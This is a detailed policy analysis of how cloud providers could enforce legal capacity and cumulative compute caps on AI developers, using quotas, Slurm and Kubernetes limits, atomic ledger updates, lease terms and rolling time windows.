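A university is one legal entity with many laboratories that work mostly independently. If they all share one allowance, chemists compete with AI researchers for chips, but if each laboratory has its own, several can pool them for one large run. Consortia make this worse, since ten universities that set up a joint company to rent chips could end up with eleven allowances. The provider can avoid that by counting the company's use against the members' allowances, but the members could still use all ten allowances on one model unless the regulator also had a rule on joint projects.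 Where a government runs all the universities, the control test could instead be too strict, since it might make them a single customer.

The operator itself is the hardest customer to handle. A licensed operator may have its own AI lab, which may be the largest user of the operator's chips and may have no contract or bill. Heim and colleagues argue that a company must not escape the rules by calling its use internal or by not identifying itself as a customer. Egan and Heim also consider covering in-house compute, but expect this to require new legal authority.

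Without such a rule, the operator could train models of any size while competitors who rented from it had to stop at 4,000 chips. The operator should therefore open an account for its lab and meter it like any customer's. The staff who have to refuse the lab's requests would still work for the same company, so outsiders have more reason to check this account than any other.

The control test would also count the lab together with the operator's other uses of accelerators, such as running a search engine. A limit of 4,000 chips would be unworkable for a company like that. The regulator would have to set a separate limit in the operator's license and decide which internal work counted toward it.

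### Nvidia's customer lists

In 2026, reporters described several attempts by Nvidia to control who received its chips. In July, Constantin reported in *Nvidia builds a white list* (2026) that the company had more than halved its list of approved Asian buyers and tightened its vetting in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. Later reports covered the buyers' own customers.

In August the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had told some cloud providers to lease its chips only to customers it approved. These providers belonged to a program in which Nvidia promised to rent capacity in new data centers and guaranteed a minimum revenue. The newspaper also said that Nvidia had paused some deals because partners resented the interference and people at Nvidia worried about antitrust law. Nvidia denied the pause, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after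 reported partner backlash*. A spokesperson said the program was "still in place", but it is unclear from that statement whether Nvidia had been choosing the customers.

Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the 49 percent limit on Chinese business when reporters first asked about it in November, though later reports treated it as the company's stated policy. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that some sellers of Nvidia chips went further and told neoclouds they would supply nothing if any of the capacity went to Chinese companies.

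At the end of the month, Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relayed a report from the technology publication The Information. According to the report, neoclouds now had to give Nvidia a list of their customers and the capacity each one needed before receiving any chips. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirement.

If the report is right, Nvidia can compare the customers of many competing clouds, which no single provider can do, so it could notice when one company rents from several of them. It can also hold back chips from a neocloud that refuses to answer. But the lists give the capacity customers say they need, not the chip-hours they use, and a shell company that fools the neocloud will probably fool Nvidia too. The lists also omit developers who use Google's TPUs.

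A regulator would be safer collecting this information directly from the providers than asking Nvidia for the lists. Nvidia finances some neoclouds and rents capacity from others, so it has commercial reasons to favor some of the names on them.

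## Limiting how many chips a customer holds at once

Once a provider knows which accounts belong to one customer, it has to keep their combined holdings under the capacity cap. The obvious tool is its existing quotas, the limits above which its software refuses requests for resources.

### From request to running chips

Suppose that an engineer at affiliate A, which belongs to the example customer, wants 800 H100s for a training run and asks the provider for 100 servers with eight chips each. In outline, the provider's systems handle the request like this:

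1. *Authentication.* They check the engineer's credentials and find the account that will pay.
2. *Quota check.* They add 800 chips to what the account already holds and compare the sum with its quota.
3. *Search for capacity.* They look for 100 free servers in the region the engineer chose.
4. *Placement.* The scheduler, the software that decides which job or virtual machine runs on which chips, picks particular servers, preferably close together on the network.
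5. *Start.* The servers boot and join the customer's private network, and billing begins.

Microsoft's *Check vCPU quotas* describes quota as permission to deploy machines and capacity as the machines available, so a customer with plenty of quota may still get none. A legal cap belongs with the quota check, because by then the provider knows who is asking and has not yet committed any hardware. The software would compare the account's chips with its commercial quota and the whole group's chips with the cap, and the request would have to pass both checks.

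If a request fails the quota check today, the customer gets an error message. *Amazon EC2 service quotas*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, explains that the customer can then use less or ask for a higher quota. These systems can be very strict with small customers. In *Unable to increase GPU quota*, a post on a Google developer forum, a user who needed one GPU for a speech project reports the message "Quota GPUS_ALL_REGIONS exceeded. Limit: 0.0 globally". The user asked for a higher quota, and Google's system automatically rejected the request. The project would have cost at most about $140 a month.

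The simplest rule is to refuse the whole of any request that would take a customer over the cap. A customer that holds 3,500 H100s and asks for 800 more would get none, but it could ask again for 500, and its existing chips would keep running. If the cap is a legal one, the provider should state in the error message that the limit comes from the regulator, since the sales team cannot raise it. The provider should also log each refusal, because a similar request soon afterward from a newly formed company may be a sign of structuring.

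### What AWS, Azure and Google count

AWS sets its quotas for on-demand machines, which customers rent as needed, in vCPUs (virtual processor cores) rather than accelerators. According to AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*, each account has a quota in each region for each group of machine types. The P group contains AWS's main Nvidia machines for AI training. In AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, the default quota for that group is zero, so a new customer has to ask AWS before renting one of these machines.

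A vCPU quota says little about AI compute. AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase* tells customers that they can switch between machines in the same group as long as they stay within the quota. With 192 vCPUs, a customer could run any one of these sets:

| Machines | Accelerators | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Two p4d.24xlarge | 16 A100s | about 5 |
| Twelve p5.4xlarge | 12 H100s | 12 |
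| One p6-b200.48xlarge | 8 B200s | about 18 |

The customer with the fewest chips has more than three times the computing power of the customer with the most.

Microsoft's cloud, Azure, also counts vCPUs. Each subscription, which is roughly an account, has one quota for all its machines in a region and another for each family of machines. Microsoft's *Quota operations guide* lists default quotas of 350 cores for companies with an Enterprise Agreement and 20 for customers who pay as they go.

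Google's quotas are the closest to a capacity cap because they count chips. Google Cloud asks customers to request a quota for each GPU model in each region, plus a global quota for all GPUs across regions. A customer with room for 1,000 more GPUs under a regional quota but only 600 under the global quota can start only 600. However, the global quota counts an old T4 and a new B200 as one GPU each, and Google's own TPUs have separate quotas. The global quota also applies to each project separately, and one company can have many projects. Google Cloud says that using a resource in one project does not reduce another project's quota.

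### Why these quotas are not caps

Google says quotas protect its customers by preventing unforeseen spikes in usage. Quotas also limit the bill a programming mistake or stolen password can run up, and help providers ration scarce machines. None of these purposes requires a permanent limit on a customer who pays reliably and gives notice of increases in usage, so providers let quotas grow with use.

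Much of that growth is automatic. Google offers a "quota adjuster" that monitors a customer's use and requests an increase, typically of 10 to 20 percent, when use nears the quota. The adjuster never requests a decrease. Google Cloud lists the global GPU quota among those the adjuster can raise. A customer starting with a quota of 1,000 GPUs would need between 8 and 15 such increases to pass 4,000, possibly without anyone at Google looking at the account. AWS (2025) introduced a similar feature in November 2025.

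Support staff may approve a quota request that the automatic system has rejected. AWS's *Service Quotas Automatic Management frequently asked questions* says that its support engineers sometimes do this because they can consider context that the automatic system does not. Microsoft calls some Azure quotas "non-adjustable" but still directs customers who want to change them to its support team.

Separate regional quotas multiply a customer's allowance, just as extra accounts do. A company with five accounts, each with a quota in four regions, has 20 quotas for the same kind of machine. If each quota allows 500 H100s, the company can hold 10,000.

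### Borg, Kubernetes and Slurm

Google's internal cluster manager, Borg, had quotas long before there was a market for rented AI chips. According to *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma et al., 2015), a team at Google bought quota for an amount of processing, memory and disk at a certain priority, usually for some months. If a job needed more than the team had bought, Borg rejected it on submission, before the scheduler looked for a machine.

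In Borg, Google's cluster manager, Google sold high-priority quota only up to the capacity of its machines. Every team had infinite quota at the lowest priority, where jobs ran if there was room. The quotas therefore determined whose jobs got priority when machines were scarce, but a team could use far more than it had bought when machines were idle. A legal cap cannot exempt low-priority use in this way, because chips that would otherwise sit idle train a model as well as any others. The cap has to include spot capacity, for which AWS and Azure currently keep separate quotas.

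Kubernetes, an open-source system, lets an administrator divide a cluster into namespaces, often one per team, and attach a "ResourceQuota" to each. The example in Kubernetes' *Resource Quotas* limits a namespace to four GPUs. If a user requests a fifth, Kubernetes rejects the request. The documentation advises administrators to restrict who can change or delete the quota, and this restriction would be essential for a cap. It also states that lowering a quota does not affect anything already running, so a provider that introduced a cap would need another way to take back chips from customers already over the limit.

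A ResourceQuota applies to one namespace in one cluster, so a customer with ten clusters could reach the limit in each. The developers of Karmada, software for managing multiple Kubernetes clusters, proposed a global quota because they found it impractical to control total use by setting a separate quota in every cluster.

Slurm, a scheduler that many supercomputing centers use, comes closer to what a per-customer cap needs. Its accounts can be nested to any depth. ManKier's *sacctmgr*, a manual page for the tool that manages them, gives the example of chemistry and physics accounts under a science account. An administrator can limit the total number of GPUs that an account and everything beneath it use at once. If a new job would exceed the limit, Slurm keeps it in the queue until other jobs finish. A provider could make the example customer's parent company the top account and put affiliates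 A, B and C under it.

The provider would have to configure Slurm's limits carefully. When administrators have set the same kind of limit at several levels, Slurm uses the first one it finds in a fixed order, according to *Resource Limits* by SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm. Limits for a class of jobs come before limits for an account, so if an administrator allowed 6,000 GPUs for urgent jobs, that limit could override an account limit of 4,000. For a legal cap, the lowest limit should always apply.

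Customers can also get around limits that count each chip model separately. In SchedMD's *Ticket 5150*, a customer asks about limiting an account to two GPUs of each of three models. SchedMD replies that users could exceed those limits by requesting GPUs without naming a model, and recommends requiring them to name one. A provider with a single limit in H100-equivalents could instead count an unspecified chip as the fastest model available until the scheduler assigns one.

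### Turning a quota into a cap

The first change is a ceiling that employees cannot raise on their own. The provider could store the legal cap separately from its commercial quotas and apply whichever is lower. Sales and support staff could still raise quotas, but only up to the cap. Changing the cap should require approval from the regulator and from two employees in different departments. Google already has something similar, since its quota adjuster does not request increases for quotas with a manual cap.

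The regulator could also digitally sign each customer's cap, and the provider's software could reject any unsigned cap. This would stop a salesperson or a hacker from changing a cap, but not a provider that wanted to cheat, because the provider can rewrite its own software.

The provider also needs a single count, in H100-equivalents, of the accelerators each customer holds across all regions and products. At present, products can have independent limits. For example, AWS sells *Capacity Blocks*, which reserve GPU machines for a short period starting up to eight weeks ahead. Machines in a block do not count toward the customer's on-demand quota, according to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*, so a customer that has used up its quota can still reserve a block.

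Finally, the count has to cover the customer and all its affiliates. Capacity Blocks are the nearest existing example. AWS lets customers group their accounts into an "organization", whose accounts can together reserve at most 256 machines for any date. That is 2,048 H100s if the customer chooses AWS's eight-chip machines, about half of the example customer's cap, but only 256 if it chooses the single-chip version.

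A group that the customer sets up for itself is not a reliable basis for a legal cap, though, because an affiliate that wanted more chips could create its own organization. Microsoft's *Azure Quota Groups* describes a similar feature that lets a company share quota among subscriptions it chooses. To enforce a cap, the provider would have to form the groups from its own identity checks and prevent customers from changing them.

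Counting chips by parent company also handles shared reservations. AWS lets one account reserve GPUs and share them with others in its organization, and Microsoft has tested sharing between Azure subscriptions. If affiliates A and B share 1,000 chips, the provider can count those chips once toward the parent's total, whichever affiliate is using them.

Mergers are harder to handle because an admission check can only refuse further requests. If two customers with 3,000 H100s each come under common control, the new group holds 6,000. The rules would need to give the group a deadline for returning the 2,000 chips above the cap, and let the provider choose which chips to take back if the group missed the deadline.

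### Two requests at the same moment

Even if the provider counts chips correctly, a customer can exceed the cap when two requests arrive together. Suppose the example customer's affiliates hold 3,000 H100s, and A and B each ask for 800 more in the same second. Either request alone would bring the total to 3,800, which is allowed. If the software checks both requests before recording either, both pass and the customer ends up with 4,600.

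The remedy is an *atomic* update, in which no other request can change the total between the check and the recording of the result. An early Kubernetes design document does this by giving each quota record a version number and accepting an update only if the version has not changed since the software read it. The same method would work for a cap:

1. Find the customer group that the account belongs to.
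2. Convert the request into H100-equivalents. Call the result *r*.
3. Read the group's current total *h*, its cap *C* and the record's version number.
4. If *h* + *r* > *C*, refuse the request and log the refusal.
5. Otherwise, change the total to *h* + *r* and raise the version number by one, but only if the version is still the one from step 3. If it has changed, return to step 3.
6. Search for free chips and start them. If there are not enough, subtract *r* from the total.
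7. When the customer returns chips, wait until they have stopped, then subtract them.

In the example, the software reads a total of 3,000 and version 71 for both requests. A's update succeeds, making the total 3,800 and the version 72. B's update fails because the version is no longer 71. The software reads the record again, finds that B's request would bring the total to 4,600, and rejects it.

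The software adds chips to a customer's recorded total before they start and subtracts them after they stop, so a crash partway through will leave the total too high instead of too low. An overcount is unfair to the customer until someone corrects it, but it does not break the cap. AWS's on-demand quotas leave out machines that are still starting or stopping, which a cap would have to include. Azure's quotas count too much for this purpose, since they include machines that the customer has switched off and whose hardware it has released. The provider should also regularly compare the recorded total with a list of the servers each customer actually holds.

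Checking one record at a time slows a system down. The Kubernetes document describes this slowdown as a deliberate tradeoff. The delay should hardly matter for a cap, because a customer that wants 800 chips for a week can wait a second for an answer.

A central record could still become unreachable if a network link between regions failed. The provider could divide the cap in advance, for instance into 2,500 chips for America and 1,500 for Europe, and have each region enforce its own share. The total would then stay within 4,000 even if the regions lost contact. Azure's quota groups are similar in that a customer moves quota from the group to a subscription, and Azure checks each new machine against that subscription's share. However, an affiliate in America can't use Europe's unused allowance until someone transfers it.

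### Bare metal and leased buildings

The admission check depends on customers coming back to the provider whenever they want more chips. Large AI developers may instead lease thousands of servers, or a whole building, for years. They often lease the servers as *bare metal*, which means physical machines without the provider's virtualization software. The customer then runs its own copy of Slurm or Kubernetes and decides which jobs get which chips. The provider could ask for a quota in that software, but the customer's administrators could remove it.

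In these cases, the provider must apply the cap to the hardware it hands over. If a lease covers 4,000 H100s and the customer has no others, the customer stays within the cap however its scheduler divides them. If the lease covers 3,000, the provider should enter all of them in the group's record, leaving 1,000 for everything else the customer rents. The provider should count leased chips even when they are idle, as AWS already does with unused capacity reservations.

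The lease should state the limit in H100-equivalents, because a limit in servers or megawatts would allow more compute after an upgrade. Replacing the H100s in 500 eight-chip servers with B200s would raise the customer's capacity from 4,000 H100-equivalents to about 9,100. The lease should also forbid subletting without the provider's consent and let the provider disconnect servers above the cap. A provider that took chips away from a customer partway through a long lease signed before the cap might owe damages, so the law introducing the cap would have to override such leases or allow time for them to expire.

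The operator can assign specific racks to each customer and keep an inventory of serial numbers. A site with 20,000 H100s would need at least five unrelated customers to fill it, so a developer could no longer lease a whole site of that size. If the operator connects a replacement server before disconnecting the broken one, a customer at its limit briefly goes over it. To prevent this, the operator should disconnect the broken server first, or the regulator should allow a small number of spares.

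The operator should then separate the customers' networks. Large training runs depend on very fast links between chips, and the operator can set the switches so that each customer's servers can reach only one another. Two customers secretly working together could then connect their clusters only over the internet, which is slower. If a customer manages its own network, the operator would instead have to ensure that no cables connect its cluster to another customer's.

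Even on bare metal, the operator usually keeps some control over each machine. Servers normally contain a small management computer that can turn them off remotely, and the operator can also cut a rack's power or network connection. These measures are much cruder than refusing a request because they stop every job on the affected machines, including permitted ones. A provider would therefore do better to check the number of chips before handing over the building than to try to remove the excess later.

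## Limiting total compute over time

A capacity cap does not limit how long a customer keeps its chips, so the provider also has to track each customer's total compute and stop supplying chips when that total reaches the cumulative cap. Public supercomputer centers similarly give research projects a fixed amount of computing time, so their rules are a useful guide.

### The compute ledger

The provider's compute ledger works in six steps:

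1. *Meter.* The provider records when an account receives each machine and when it gives the machine back.
2. *Weight.* The software multiplies the chip-hours by the chip's speed relative to an H100.
3. *Charge.* It adds the result to the parent company's total, whichever affiliate used the chips.
4. *Compare.* It checks the total against the cap.
5. *Warn.* It notifies the customer when the total gets close to the cap.
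6. *Stop.* At the cap, the provider refuses further requests and takes back the chips in use.

One day in the example customer's ledger might look like this:

| Affiliate | Chips | Hours | Chip-hours | Weight | Charge in H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 H100s | 24 | 24,000 | 1 | 24,000 |
| B | 500 B200s | 10 | 5,000 | 2.28 | 11,400 |
| C | 600 A100s | 24 | 14,400 | 0.315 | 4,500 |
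| Parent's total | | | | | 39,900 |

The day uses up 1.4 percent of the yearly allowance of 2.81 million chip-hours.

Research centers already weight chips this way. Jefferson Lab, a US physics laboratory, charged two GPU-hours for each hour on a K20 because that chip was twice as fast as the year's reference chip. The laboratory can change the reference chip from year to year, but a regulator should keep it fixed or adjust the cap to match, because the same number of hours would allow more compute if the reference chip were faster.

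The weights should also depend only on speed. NERSC, a US Department of Energy computing center, doubles or quadruples its charge for urgent jobs and halves it for GPU jobs on at least 128 servers (*QOSes and Charges*). If a cloud provider used those charges to count compute toward the cap, a customer could get twice as much compute by running one big GPU job, the kind of use the cap is meant to restrict.

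Customers may ask for a refund of their compute hours when a job fails. Renaud (2025) says in *OLCF Best Practices & New User Overview* that Oak Ridge National Laboratory does not give refunds, though it may delay lowering a project's priority. Under a legal cap, the provider could reasonably credit hours lost because its own hardware was broken. It should not credit hours lost to the customer's software errors, since it cannot easily tell a failed job from a successful one that the customer reports as failed.

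### Four ways to count time

The ledger also needs a rule for when old use stops counting. Call the allowance B, which is 2.81 million chip-hours for the example customer. The main options are:

- *Fixed calendar window:* use since January 1 ≤ B.
- *Rolling window:* use in the past 365 days ≤ B, at every moment.
- *Token bucket:* the customer has a credit balance that grows by r chip-hours a day, up to a maximum of M, and shrinks as the customer uses chips. Over T days, the customer can use at most M + r × T.
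- *Lifetime total:* all use to date ≤ B. A per-model version counts only the compute that went into one model.

The calendar window is the easiest to explain, but it has a serious flaw because a customer can use two allowances back to back. Suppose the example customer uses nothing until the evening of December 2 and then takes 4,000 H100s. It finishes its allowance at midnight on New Year's Eve, just as its recorded usage resets to zero, so it can keep using the same chips until January 30. In about 59 days, it has used 5.6 million chip-hours, which at 40 percent utilization is 8 × 10^24 FLOP in one uninterrupted run.

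Under a rolling window, the December hours still count on January 1. The customer has to wait about 336 days, until the first of those hours are a year old, before it can use more chips.

Letting customers carry over unused hours would make the calendar problem worse. *Accounting Core-h*, from the Göttingen computing center GWDG, describes quarterly allowances in core-hours (one processor core for one hour), with unused hours carried over once. A project with 400,000 core-hours a quarter could save its first allowance, use 800,000 at the end of the second quarter, and immediately start on the next 400,000. Under a yearly cap with the same rule, the example customer could use three budgets in 88 days.

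A rolling window can also let customers exceed the cap if the provider updates it in large steps. RWTH Aachen University lets projects use three months' quota over any three consecutive months. An earlier version of the rule, in the university's *Slurm Accounting*, calculated the hours available by adding the quotas for the previous, current and next months and subtracting use in the previous and current months. By that formula, a project with 2,000 core-hours a month could use 6,000 in January, none in February and 6,000 in March, twice the intended maximum for three months. A cloud provider could avoid this by storing one total per day and dropping each total only when the whole day is more than 365 days old.

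The token bucket, which network engineers use to limit data traffic, needs even less storage because the provider keeps only a balance and the time of the last update. To keep every 365-day period within B, the regulator has to choose the bucket's capacity, M, and its daily refill, r, so that M + 365 × r is no more than B. If M were B and r were B ÷ 365, a customer could use a full bucket and then the refill as it arrives, for a total of 2B in the first year. M could instead be a quarter of B, for example, with the other three quarters arriving over the year. The customer could then run 4,000 chips for about eight days, or about 240 chips all year with the full bucket in reserve.

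The next table compares the rules for a customer that starts with its full allowance and plans its use to get the most compute. The last column gives the shortest time in which the customer could perform 10^25 FLOP at 40 percent utilization, which uses two and a half budgets.

| Rule | Most chip-hours in 59 days | Most in 365 days | Shortest time to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 5.6 million | 5.6 million | 409 days |
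| Rolling 365 days | 2.8 million | 2.8 million | 745 days |
| Token bucket, M = B | 3.3 million | 5.6 million | 548 days |
| Token bucket, M = B ÷ 4 | 1.0 million | 2.8 million | 3 years |
| Lifetime total of B | 2.8 million | 2.8 million | Never |

The rolling window is probably the best default because it enforces the limit the regulator wrote, 10^25 FLOP in any 365 days, and lets customers choose when to use their compute. The smaller token bucket is better if the regulator mainly worries about short, intense runs. A lifetime total would be very restrictive, since a company that used 4,000 chips would have to leave the cloud permanently after 29 days. The company would also have a strong reason to start again under another name.

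### How supercomputer centers ration time

INCITE, a US program, gives researchers time on the Department of Energy's largest supercomputers. For 2026, it gave time to 75 of the 143 projects that applied (OLCF, 2026). One of them, a University of Michigan project to build foundation models for materials science, received a million node-hours on Aurora, the supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory. Each Aurora node is a server with six GPUs, so the project received six million GPU-hours, more than twice the example customer's allowance, before any weighting for speed. For 2027, INCITE anticipates awards of 500,000 to 2 million node-hours, according to its *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors*.

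The centers are allocating a scarce public resource and do not want machines to sit idle, so many are lenient about overruns. ALCF's *Queue and Scheduling Policy* lets an INCITE project at Argonne that has used up its allocation keep running jobs, usually at low priority. For the first 11 months of the year, the project's largest jobs keep their normal priority until it reaches 125 percent of its allocation. Oak Ridge also lowers the priority of such projects instead of disabling them. A legal cap could not allow such overruns, just as it could not copy Borg's unlimited low-priority quota.

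Another Department of Energy program has a firmer limit, though on requests. The DOE Office of Science's *ALCC Allocation Request Cap* allows each project to request at most 2 million of the 20 million node-hours available on Frontier. The department rejects larger requests without review.

RWTH Aachen's *Computing Time Accounting* describes both soft and hard limits. A project that exceeds its three-month quota only moves to a low-priority queue. If it uses more than six times its monthly quota in four weeks, it cannot submit new jobs until its use falls. If it uses more than double its quota for the whole project, it cannot submit new jobs for the rest of the project's term.

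Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer, is closer to the example customer in scale. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* offers between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours for projects of 6 or 12 months. The GPUs are similar to the H100, and the upper figure is half the example customer's allowance. Isambard's managers expect projects to spread their use evenly, and say that using a year's allocation in one month, as the example customer's capacity cap allows, would be unfair to others.

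### Slurm's limits, and how decay weakens them

Many of these centers use Slurm, the scheduler that can also enforce a capacity cap. Its GrpTRESMins setting limits the total minutes of a resource that an account and everything beneath it may use. *SLURM GPU billing*, from the Bulgarian supercomputer Discoverer, gives the example of a project with 5,000 GPU-hours. The administrator sets the limit to 300,000 GPU-minutes, and once the project has used them, it cannot run more GPU jobs until its allocation is renewed or extended. The equivalent limit for the example customer would be about 169 million GPU-minutes.

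Discoverer also limits a combined total of GPU time, memory use and processor use. A project that requests too much memory can reach this limit first and lose its remaining GPU-hours. The combined limit makes sense for sharing servers fairly, but the GPU total is enough for a compute cap.

By default, Slurm gradually forgives past use. SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin* explains that recorded use has a half-life, normally seven days, so an hour counts as half an hour after a week and a quarter after two. If a customer uses the same amount every day, its recorded total levels off at

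recorded total = daily use × half-life ÷ ln 2

The example customer uses 96,000 chip-hours a day when running 4,000 chips at full capacity. If recorded usage decayed with a seven-day half-life, the customer's total would never exceed about 970,000 chip-hours, roughly a third of the cap, so it could run those chips indefinitely without reaching the cap.

Decay is useful at research centers. MARCC, a computing center in Maryland, introduced it in 2020 to fix two problems with quarterly resets. Groups that used up their hours early had to wait even if machines were idle, and groups that had saved their hours rushed to use them just before the reset. In MARCC's sample account, a group had used about 854,000 hours in the quarter, but only 501,000 still counted against it. MARCC regards the difference as a bonus for regular use, but under a legal cap it would be excess compute.

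An administrator can turn decay off and have Slurm reset the totals every day, week, month, quarter or year. These are all calendar windows, so they have the double-budget problem described above. A provider that wanted a rolling window would have to calculate the total in its own ledger and regularly update Slurm with each customer's remaining budget. The provider should also lock the setting that multiplies a job's recorded use, because an administrator could exempt a class of jobs from the cap by setting it to zero.

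### Charging before the job runs

If the provider counts only hours already used toward the cap, a job that starts just under the cap can run past it. Suppose the example customer has used 2.8 million chip-hours and has 10,000 left. It asks for 4,000 H100s for a week, and the provider agrees because the customer's total is still below the cap. The job uses 672,000 chip-hours, which puts the customer 24 percent over its annual cap.

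The National Supercomputer Centre in Sweden (NSC) stops projects from starting normal jobs when their recent use reaches 1.5 times their allocation. According to NSC's *The hard limit for how much computing time a project may use*, jobs can last up to seven days. NSC does not stop a running job to make room for others, so a project can start long jobs on a quiet Sunday evening and occupy the machines for much of the following week.

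To avoid an overshoot, the provider has to charge for the whole job before it starts. It approves a request only if

hours used + hours reserved for running jobs + chips × hours requested × weight ≤ B

The customer in the example would then be limited to 4,000 chips for two and a half hours, or 59 chips for a week. When a job ends early, the provider cancels the unused part of the charge. Two affiliates could still request compute at the same moment, so the provider must perform the check and the charge as a single atomic update, as with the capacity cap.

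According to Isambard's *Slurm*, Isambard-AI already reserves credits based on the resources and time a user requests, and releases them when the job finishes. A project may therefore have to wait even if it has not used all its hours. The instructions advise users to request about as much time as they expect to need.

Slurm's "safe" option starts a job only if the account has enough of its compute limit left for the job to finish. SchedMD notes that Slurm will then let the job finish even if an administrator lowers the limit. Another setting, GrpTRESRunMins, limits the total time that an account can have committed to running jobs. NSC uses it to stop projects from committing more than a month's GPU-hours at once, according to its *Scheduling policy and limits*. A regulator that might need to lower a cap quickly would want a limit like this, since it restricts how much compute a customer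 can lock in beforehand.

Cloud customers often rent machines without saying when they will return them. The provider could treat such a rental as a series of 24-hour leases and deduct each one from the customer's compute allowance before it begins. A customer without enough allowance for the next lease would know a day ahead that it would lose the machines.

A cumulative cap would also restrict long leases. A one-year lease on 4,000 H100s would use 35 million chip-hours, more than 12 times the example customer's allowance, so the provider could not sign it even though it satisfies the capacity cap. A developer that wanted a whole building for several years would need a much higher cumulative cap.

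The provider also has to update the ledger often. NERSC finalizes its accounts once a day and then restricts projects with negative balances. With daily updates and no advance charges, the example customer could exceed its allowance by about 96,000 chip-hours, or 3.4 percent. With monthly bills, the excess could be 2.88 million chip-hours, which is more than the allowance itself.

### Warnings

Heim and Egan proposed warnings at 50 and 80 percent of a threshold that triggers identity checks, and these warnings would also suit the ledger. They consider continuous monitoring important when the customer has not fixed its use in advance.

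If the example customer ran at full capacity, it would get the first warning after about 15 days and the second after 23. It would then have six days left to finish its work or ask the regulator for more compute. A customer that spread its use evenly over the year would have 73 days left at the second warning. The provider could therefore add a warning based on time, for instance when the allowance will run out within two weeks at the current rate. The provider should base all warnings on hours reserved for running jobs as well as hours used, or a customer with long jobs could get them too late to change its plans.

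### Stopping a customer's work

When an account reaches its GrpTRESMins limit, Slurm kills all of the account's running jobs that use the limited resource, unless the administrator has set the "safe" option. If a cloud provider shut down a customer's machines this way, the customer could lose days of training, and a service that many people were using could go down.

Training is the easier of the two to stop because developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of a model and its training state that let them resume later. A checkpoint for a model with a trillion parameters might take up about 16 terabytes, which would take less than three minutes to save at 100 gigabytes per second. Developers already have a reason to plan for interruptions, since the supercomputing center NERSC charges a quarter of the usual price for GPU jobs that it may interrupt after the first two hours.

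A two-hour grace period should therefore be enough, and the provider can take it out of the customer's allowance. If the time were added to the allowance, customers would use it to keep training. For 4,000 H100s, two hours is 8,000 chip-hours, or 0.3 percent of the yearly cap. The provider would reserve these chip-hours at the start and order the customer to save its work when only the reserve was left.

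A provider can let customers who reach the cap keep access to their files. NERSC lets users with no compute hours left log in and read their data, and Oak Ridge gives projects a month after they end to retrieve important data. A cloud provider could offer similar access through ordinary servers without accelerators.

Live services are harder to stop because other people depend on them. The customer could set aside part of its allowance for them. Keeping 100 H100s running all year would take 876,000 chip-hours, nearly a third of the total. The rest would be enough to train on the other 3,900 for almost 21 days. The customer could also tell the provider which machines to switch off last, so the provider would not need to know what each one was doing.

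Some customers will plan badly and run out anyway. A regulator could let them keep a small number of chips while they moved their users elsewhere. If the example customer kept 100 H100s for 30 days, it would go over its cap by 72,000 chip-hours, or 2.6 percent. The customer could secretly train on these chips, but having so few would limit its gains. In a rolling window, the extra hours would also count against its cap for the next year and delay its return to full capacity.

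### Training that continues the next year

A checkpoint also lets a customer continue training the same model when its allowance returns. The example customer could train on 4,000 H100s for 29 days, wait 336 days, and train for another 29. Midway through a third burst, 745 days after starting the first, it would have used 10^25 FLOP to train one model. Without the cumulative cap, the same training would have taken 73 days.

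A yearly cap therefore slows the training of a large model without limiting its final size. The delay may still be worth a lot, since it gives officials two years to notice what the customer is doing. But a regulator that wants no model above 10^25 FLOP needs a per-model total as well:

compute in a model = compute in the checkpoint it started from + compute added since

Without the first term, a developer could rename a half-finished model, or start with a model it bought or downloaded, and count compute from zero.

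A cloud provider cannot calculate this total from its ledger, so customers would have to declare it, perhaps whenever they asked for more than a tenth of their yearly allowance. The provider could check that customers did not declare more compute than they had received, but this would not catch dishonest customers, who would declare less.

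## Counting reserved, on-demand and spot capacity

Both caps depend on when a customer starts to hold a chip, which can be unclear. A customer may book chips in January, start machines on them in March and leave half of them idle until April. It may also rent chips that the provider can take back within a minute.

### How providers sell chips

*Reserved capacity* guarantees the customer chips for a set period. AI developers often sign for 12 to 36 months, according to eWeek's *SF Compute Raises $40M to Build Marketplace for AI Compute Capacity*. To reserve a large cluster, a customer tells its Google account team how many machines it wants and for which dates. Google Cloud's *Reserve capacity through your account team* explains that the customer pays for the whole period whether or not it uses the chips, and cannot cancel once Google starts preparing them. AWS, by contrast, lets a customer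 cancel an immediate reservation at any time, but a reservation for a future date comes with a minimum commitment, according to AWS's *Reserve compute capacity with EC2 On-Demand Capacity Reservations*.

Some long commitments, such as AWS's one- and three-year Savings Plans, give the customer a lower price without reserving any machines. For these commitments, a provider should therefore count nothing toward a cap until the customer starts a machine.

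Providers also sell short reservations for AI training. AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work* says a Capacity Block can last from 1 to 14 days, or a whole number of weeks up to 26. AWS starts shutting down most machines 30 minutes before the block ends to clean them for the next customer. Google's similar "calendar mode" lets customers reserve up to 80 GPU machines for up to 90 days.

*On-demand* machines start only if the provider has some free, and then run until the customer stops them. The only GPUs Google sells this way are those for smaller jobs.

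*Spot* machines use capacity that would otherwise be idle. Google discounts them by up to 91 percent but may reclaim them at any time. Google Cloud's *Spot VMs* says a machine gets up to 30 seconds to shut down, and customers can ask for a warning 120 seconds before that. Azure gives 30 seconds' notice, according to Microsoft's *Use Azure Spot Virtual Machines*. Saving a trillion-parameter model could take almost three minutes even on fast storage, so a developer training one on spot chips would have to save it regularly instead of waiting for the warning.

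These products come under different quotas:

| Purchase | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Long reservation | Counts toward the on-demand quota, even if unused | Google raises the quota to fit the reservation |
| Short training block | No quota, but at most 256 machines per organization | No quota, but at most 80 machines |
| On-demand | On-demand quota | Standard quota |
| Spot | Separate spot quota in each region | Separate "preemptible" quota, once Google has granted one |

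A customer can use up one quota and keep buying under another. At Google, the quota doesn't limit the largest reservations, because Google automatically raises it when they start. A provider that enforced a cap only by lowering its on-demand quotas would miss most of the ways to get a big cluster.

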